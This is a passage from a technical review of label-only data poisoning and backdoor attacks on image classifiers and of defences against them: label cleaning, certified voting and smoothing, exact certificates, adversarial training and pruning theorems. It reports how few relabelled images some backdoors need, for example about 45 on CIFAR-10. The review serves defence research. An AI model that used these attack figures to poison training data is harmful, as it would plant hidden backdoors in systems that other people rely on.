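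### How far these tests reach

Dey and Islam tested one dataset, one network, one attack size and one working trigger. Their version of the patch trigger produced only a weak backdoor, so they draw no conclusions from it. They have released the labels for three of the four attacks, but not for the dog-to-cat attack, which produced several of their most striking results.

The choice of encoder is a bigger limitation, as they acknowledge. DINOv2 never saw the attacked labels, but it could already classify 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly by their nearest neighbours. An experiment on images less like those DINOv2 was trained on, such as medical scans, would show how much of the benefit comes from not using the labels and how much from the encoder's earlier training.

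An owner with such a good encoder would also have little reason to train a small network from scratch. The large pretrained network that Jha and colleagues used, on which FLIP's success rate dropped to 40%, reached 94.3% accuracy on ordinary images without any label cleaning, higher than any cleaned model in Dey and Islam's tests. Neither paper combines a pretrained network with label cleaning, although this is probably the most realistic case.

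### Another label-only backdoor

Label cleaning did badly in a test on a different attack. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed a backdoor that changes only labels. Its trigger is a variation that occurs naturally in the dataset, usually in colour. They relabel the images outside the target class that show this variation most strongly. When they ran cleanlab, many of the wrong labels had confidence scores as high as correct ones, and the tool didn't separate them effectively. They limit this finding to the model, data and settings they used. They didn't delete the flagged images and retrain, so the test doesn't show how much of the attack would have survived.

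This attack needs far fewer changes than FLIP. On CIFAR-10, relabelling 0.1% of the images outside the target class, or about 45 images, gave a success rate of 98.5%. These images would make up under 1% of the target class, too few to stand out from ordinary labelling errors. When the attacker could choose from only a tenth of the dataset, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time, whereas FLIP did no better than random relabelling when choosing from a fifth. A single annotator who labels a large batch might therefore be a threat after all. However, the attacker can't choose the trigger freely and has to run each test image through a generator. In these experiments, the generator also received the image's true class.

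Features that don't depend on the suspect labels may also help here. On CIFAR-100, activation clustering and spectral signatures left the attack success rate almost unchanged, at 95% and 98%. Two other defences reduced it to 1.3% and zero. One first trains on the images without their labels, and the other, from the same research group as the attack, uses the pretrained encoder CLIP. Xu and colleagues call the link between label-free training and these results plausible but unproven. Since the relabelled images don't have to resemble the target class, comparing each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in a frozen encoder's features should find many of them, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

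They also tested training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels. Their own attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at 100% under these methods. Results were erratic against a version of FLIP with an optimised trigger. For example, Bootstrap, which trains partly on the network's own predictions instead of the given labels, reduced the success rate from 78% to 14% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 65% to 94% on CIFAR-100.

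Repairing the trained model with trusted data reduced attack success more consistently. Xu and colleagues gave the defender 2,500 correctly labelled images, equal to 5% of CIFAR-10, to use in the repair. Four of the seven repair methods reduced FLIP's success rate to 0.5% or less, and two reduced the success rate of Xu and colleagues' own attack to about 5% or less. The study used every class except the target as the source, so the FLIP figures aren't directly comparable with the 24% success rate that remained after cleaning in the dog-to-cat attack.

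## Guarantees that do not require finding the wrong labels

When the two classes looked alike, deleting suspicious labels left about a quarter of the attack in place. Certified defences don't search for wrong labels. They train the model so that changing up to a certain number of labels can't alter a prediction, and they calculate that number for each test input. On CIFAR-10, it is between about 175 and 400 for a typical image, depending on the method. That is more than the smallest known backdoors need, but far fewer than the 1,500 changes in the main FLIP attacks.

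### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many small classifiers on separate parts of the data and let them vote. Their version for changed labels has four steps:

1. Sort the training images by their pixel values and deal them out in turn to k parts, ignoring the labels.
2. Learn features from all the images, again without labels.
3. Train one classifier per part, using these features and only the labels in that part.
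4. Classify a new image by majority vote. A tie goes to the class with the lower number.

The split and the features depend only on the images, which the attacker can't change. Each changed label therefore affects only one classifier and at worst changes its vote. If the split depended on labels, changing a label could move an image between parts and affect two classifiers. Training also has to be deterministic, with a fixed order and random seed, so that votes change only when labels do.

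Suppose there are 100 parts, and an image gets 60 votes for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 10 for other classes. The most a changed label can do is move one vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the gap by two. After 14 changes the count is 46 to 44 and "cat" still wins. After 15 it is 45 to 45. If "cat" has the lower class number, it wins the tie and the prediction survives 15 changes. Otherwise it survives 14. The general formula is

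certified changes = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not.

The owner can calculate this guarantee from the labels as delivered, even if some are wrong. If the attacker changed at most 14 of them, the original labels would have produced the same prediction. That prediction may still be incorrect, because honest mistakes in the original labels also affect the votes.

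These are the results on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changed labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

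A vote among k classifiers cannot certify more than k/2 changes, so a stronger guarantee requires more classifiers, each trained on a smaller part of the data. With 1,000 parts, each classifier learns from about five images per class, yet the vote is only two percentage points less accurate than with 50 parts.

The 392 changes are 0.8% of the dataset, but the guarantee holds even if they all fall on dogs, where they would be 7.8% of that class. On a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes, splitting the training set into 400 parts certifies half of the test images against 176 changes, about a fifth of an average class. The guarantee is much weaker if the attacker can also add or remove images, and the best result on CIFAR-10 is then nine changes, at 70% accuracy.

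Cleaning the whole dataset before the split would break the guarantee, because one changed label can affect which of its neighbours a neighbour vote deletes, and those neighbours may belong to several parts. The owner would have to clean each part using only its own labels, and with only 50 images in a part, a neighbour vote would have few labels to compare.

### Randomised smoothing over labels

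In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues use random noise instead of a split. Imagine flipping every training label independently with probability q, retraining, and repeating this many times. The final prediction is the one that most of the retrained models make. Let p be the probability that a retrained model agrees with this majority. With two classes, the majority prediction survives r changed labels as long as

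r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) ÷ (2(1 − 2q) log(q ÷ (1 − q)))

With p at 0.99, this certifies 19 changes if q is 0.4, but only one if q is 0.12. More noise hides the attacker's changes better, but it also lowers p because the retrained models' predictions differ more.

Useful guarantees require p to be extremely close to 1. To certify a prediction against 100 label changes at q = 0.12, the chance of a minority prediction must be below about 10⁻¹³², which is too small to establish by retraining. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a linear classifier fitted by least squares on fixed features. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound p with a formula, without retraining.

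On CIFAR-10, predictions for half of the test images are correct and certified not to change under up to 175 label changes. Certified accuracy falls to the level of random guessing after 427. Smoothing can reduce accuracy more than voting does. On handwritten ones and sevens, the smoothed classifier was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an undefended one.

The most convincing test used photographs of dogs and fish, with 1,800 training images. A fairly crude attack could change the undefended model's prediction on more than 99% of test images by altering at most 23 training labels for each one. The smoothed model's predictions were correct and certified against up to 23 label changes on 81.3% of test images.

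The number of label changes a guarantee can cover depends heavily on the classes. For ones and sevens, Levine and Feizi later used a specialised form of voting to certify every correctly classified image against changes to 5,952 of the training labels (46%), at 95.5% accuracy. This is probably possible because the two digits are easy to tell apart without labels.

### Exact certificates for very wide networks

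Voting and smoothing give only a lower limit on how many label changes a prediction can survive, and the true number may be much higher. For extremely wide networks, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues determine exactly whether a prediction can be changed in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). As a network's layers get wider, training it becomes equivalent to fitting a support vector machine with a fixed measure of similarity between examples. They write the attacker's choice of labels, the retraining and the prediction as one optimisation problem, and a solver then determines whether any allowed set of label changes alters the prediction.

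The certificate doesn't require changing the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. But the time needed to compute it can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so the tests used graphs, such as papers linked by citations, with only 10 or 20 labelled examples per class. On one two-class citation graph with 20 labels, 79.1% of the best network's predictions were both correct and certified against one changed label, compared with 22.7% for a plain network that ignored the citations. No predictions could be certified against four changed labels.

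These figures, like those for voting and smoothing, are for an attacker who can choose different label changes for each test input. A real attacker has to choose one set of changes for the whole test set. When Sabanayagam and colleagues applied this restriction, more than 40% of predictions were unaffected by four label changes in every graph network they plotted. Per-input certificates can therefore greatly overstate the damage that one attack could do across a test set.

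In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to CIFAR-10. They regularise the support vector machine so heavily that its prediction becomes a vote among all the training labels, weighted by each example's similarity to the test image. With two classes, the attacker's best strategy is then to change the labels with the most weight until the prediction flips. Their method certifies some CIFAR-10 predictions against up to 1,000 label changes, compared with at most 500 for Levine and Feizi's vote.

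They also improved the vote by counting how many label changes each classifier needs before its vote moves. The usual count assumes that one is enough. If each of the 100 classifiers in the earlier example needed three, an attacker would need 45 changes to force a tie, so the prediction would survive at least 44. With these counts, the median number of certified changes was 219 for ten parts, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts and the same type of classifier. Ten classifiers also take much less computation to train.

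The median of 219 is still well below Levine and Feizi's 392, even though Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only correctly classified images, which should raise it. Their certificates are also exact only for infinitely wide networks. On CIFAR-10, their network has one hidden layer with no non-linear step and works on fixed features, so it is close to a linear classifier.

### Triggered inputs and known attacks

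A certificate applies to a single input, which can be an image with a trigger. If the vote on a triggered image of a dog is certified against 100 changes, no backdoor that changes 100 labels or fewer can have caused the prediction. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* states that this protection is useful only if the trigger does not already fool a model trained on clean data. Dey and Islam found that their wave trigger rarely fooled such a model, though they tested a different kind of network.

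However, the published certified numbers are for ordinary test images. A trigger might make the vote closer and so lower the certified number. Testing this would only require running an existing set of classifiers on triggered images. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives certificates designed for backdoors, but they cover attackers who change inputs, not labels.

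This table puts the CIFAR-10 certificates and attacks in order of size:

| Certificate or attack | Labels changed | Dataset share | Inputs measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack: Xu and colleagues' natural trigger | about 45 | 0.1% | Triggered | 98.5% success |
| Certificate: smoothing, Rosenfeld and colleagues | 175 | 0.35% | Ordinary | Half correct and certified |
| Certificate: ten parts, Mohgaonkar and colleagues | 219 | 0.4% | Ordinary | Half of correct predictions certified |
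| Attack: FLIP, corner patches | 300 | 0.6% | Triggered | 95% success |
| Certificate: 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi | 392 | 0.8% | Ordinary | Half correct and certified |
| Certificate: one wide network, Mohgaonkar and colleagues | 1,000 | 2% | Ordinary | Some predictions certified |
| Attack: FLIP, faint waves, Dey and Islam | 1,500 | 3% | Triggered | 99.7% success |
| Attack: BadLabel | 10,000 | 20% | Ordinary | Accuracy falls to 77% |

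The obvious objection to these guarantees is that they cover too few changes, and far fewer than BadLabel makes. To certify even one prediction against 1,500 changes, a standard vote would need to split CIFAR-10 into at least 3,000 parts, each with about 17 images and fewer than two per class.

These guarantees hold for every choice of labels, even if the attacker knows the split, the features and the training code. Cleaning methods offer no such guarantee. The class-average method, for example, missed nearly all the labels chosen to evade it. Even an uncertified prediction may be safe in practice, because FLIP was much weaker when the owner trained only the final layer of a pretrained network, and Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 classifiers also train only a final layer on fixed features.

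The guarantees are most useful against small attacks, which are the hardest to notice. In the earlier example, an owner who knew the natural error rate only roughly could miss about 200 extra errors in a class of 5,000. The 1,000-part vote protects about half of ordinary test images against nearly twice that many errors. The other half have less protection, and an attacker who can choose among several images will look for a less protected one.

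### Adversarial training

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, train a support vector machine against a simulated attacker. Each training example has a weight that reflects its influence on the decision boundary. In every round, the attacker flips the labels of a few examples chosen at random from those with the largest weights, and the model then takes one training step on the altered labels. Over many rounds, the boundary should come to depend less on any small group of labels.

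Bal and colleagues prove that this process converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to that equilibrium and takes small enough steps. This result is about training and doesn't establish how many labels can be changed before a prediction changes.

The evidence that the method is robust comes from experiments. As the number of changed labels grew, the method stayed more accurate than the alternatives, which included the pretrained language model RoBERTa on film reviews. It also withstood the attacks by Xiao and colleagues and by Paudice and colleagues. All of these attacks try to lower accuracy rather than plant a backdoor, and a new attack could be more effective. The method's advantage over certified training is that the owner doesn't have to split the data or add noise to every label.

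### Selecting training data with proofs

Developers sometimes train on only part of a dataset to save computing time. A common rule keeps the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that they are the most informative, but many of these may be mislabelled. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) proves when such a rule is worse than choosing at random.

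A developer keeps the fraction α of examples with the highest scores, and A is the score's AUROC for wrong labels. The kept examples are at least as contaminated as a random selection if A is at least 1 − α(1 − α), and at most as contaminated if A is at most α(1 − α). For a developer who keeps a quarter of the data, these thresholds are about 0.81 and 0.19. A low AUROC is good here because the developer keeps the high-scoring examples instead of deleting them.

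In one test, Horváth and colleagues mislabelled the quarter of CIFAR-10 with the largest gradients. The loss-based scores had AUROCs above 0.92, and 77% to 87% of the examples they kept were mislabelled. The alternative score comes from training three small networks briefly and ranking the examples by loss in each. If m is an example's average rank, scaled from 0 to 1, its score is m(1 − m), which is low for both the easiest and the hardest examples. Mislabelled examples tend to be hard for all three networks, so they score low. Only 3.6% of the examples this score kept were mislabelled, and a network trained on them reached 85.9% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a random quarter.

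The proof guarantees much less than the experiment achieved. The score's AUROC was 0.18, just under the threshold, and at that value the theorem allows about 24% of the kept labels to be wrong, compared with 25% in a random selection. Another theorem shows that, with enough networks, the selection excludes every wrong label that nearly all the networks rank among the hardest. This requires at least 465 networks under the most favourable assumptions, and Horváth and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem guarantees nothing with three.

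The claims for the method also require wrong labels to have higher losses than correct ones in most comparisons. This excludes an attacker who relabels only dogs that look like cats, or who uses BadLabel to make the losses overlap. The second theorem assumes that the attacker finishes changing labels before the owner draws the random networks, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can inspect those networks and then change more labels.

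The AUROC theorem holds for any wrong labels, but an owner who doesn't know which labels are wrong has to estimate the AUROC. Horváth and colleagues do this by treating a label as wrong if all three networks give it a probability below one half. If the networks give high probabilities to an attacker's wrong labels, this method counts those labels as correct and makes the selection seem cleaner than it is.

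These theorems don't address backdoors, and even a selection that looks clean may contain enough wrong labels to create one. In the CIFAR-10 test, 450 of the 12,500 kept examples (3.6%) had wrong labels. FLIP has succeeded with 300 wrong labels in a dataset four times as large.
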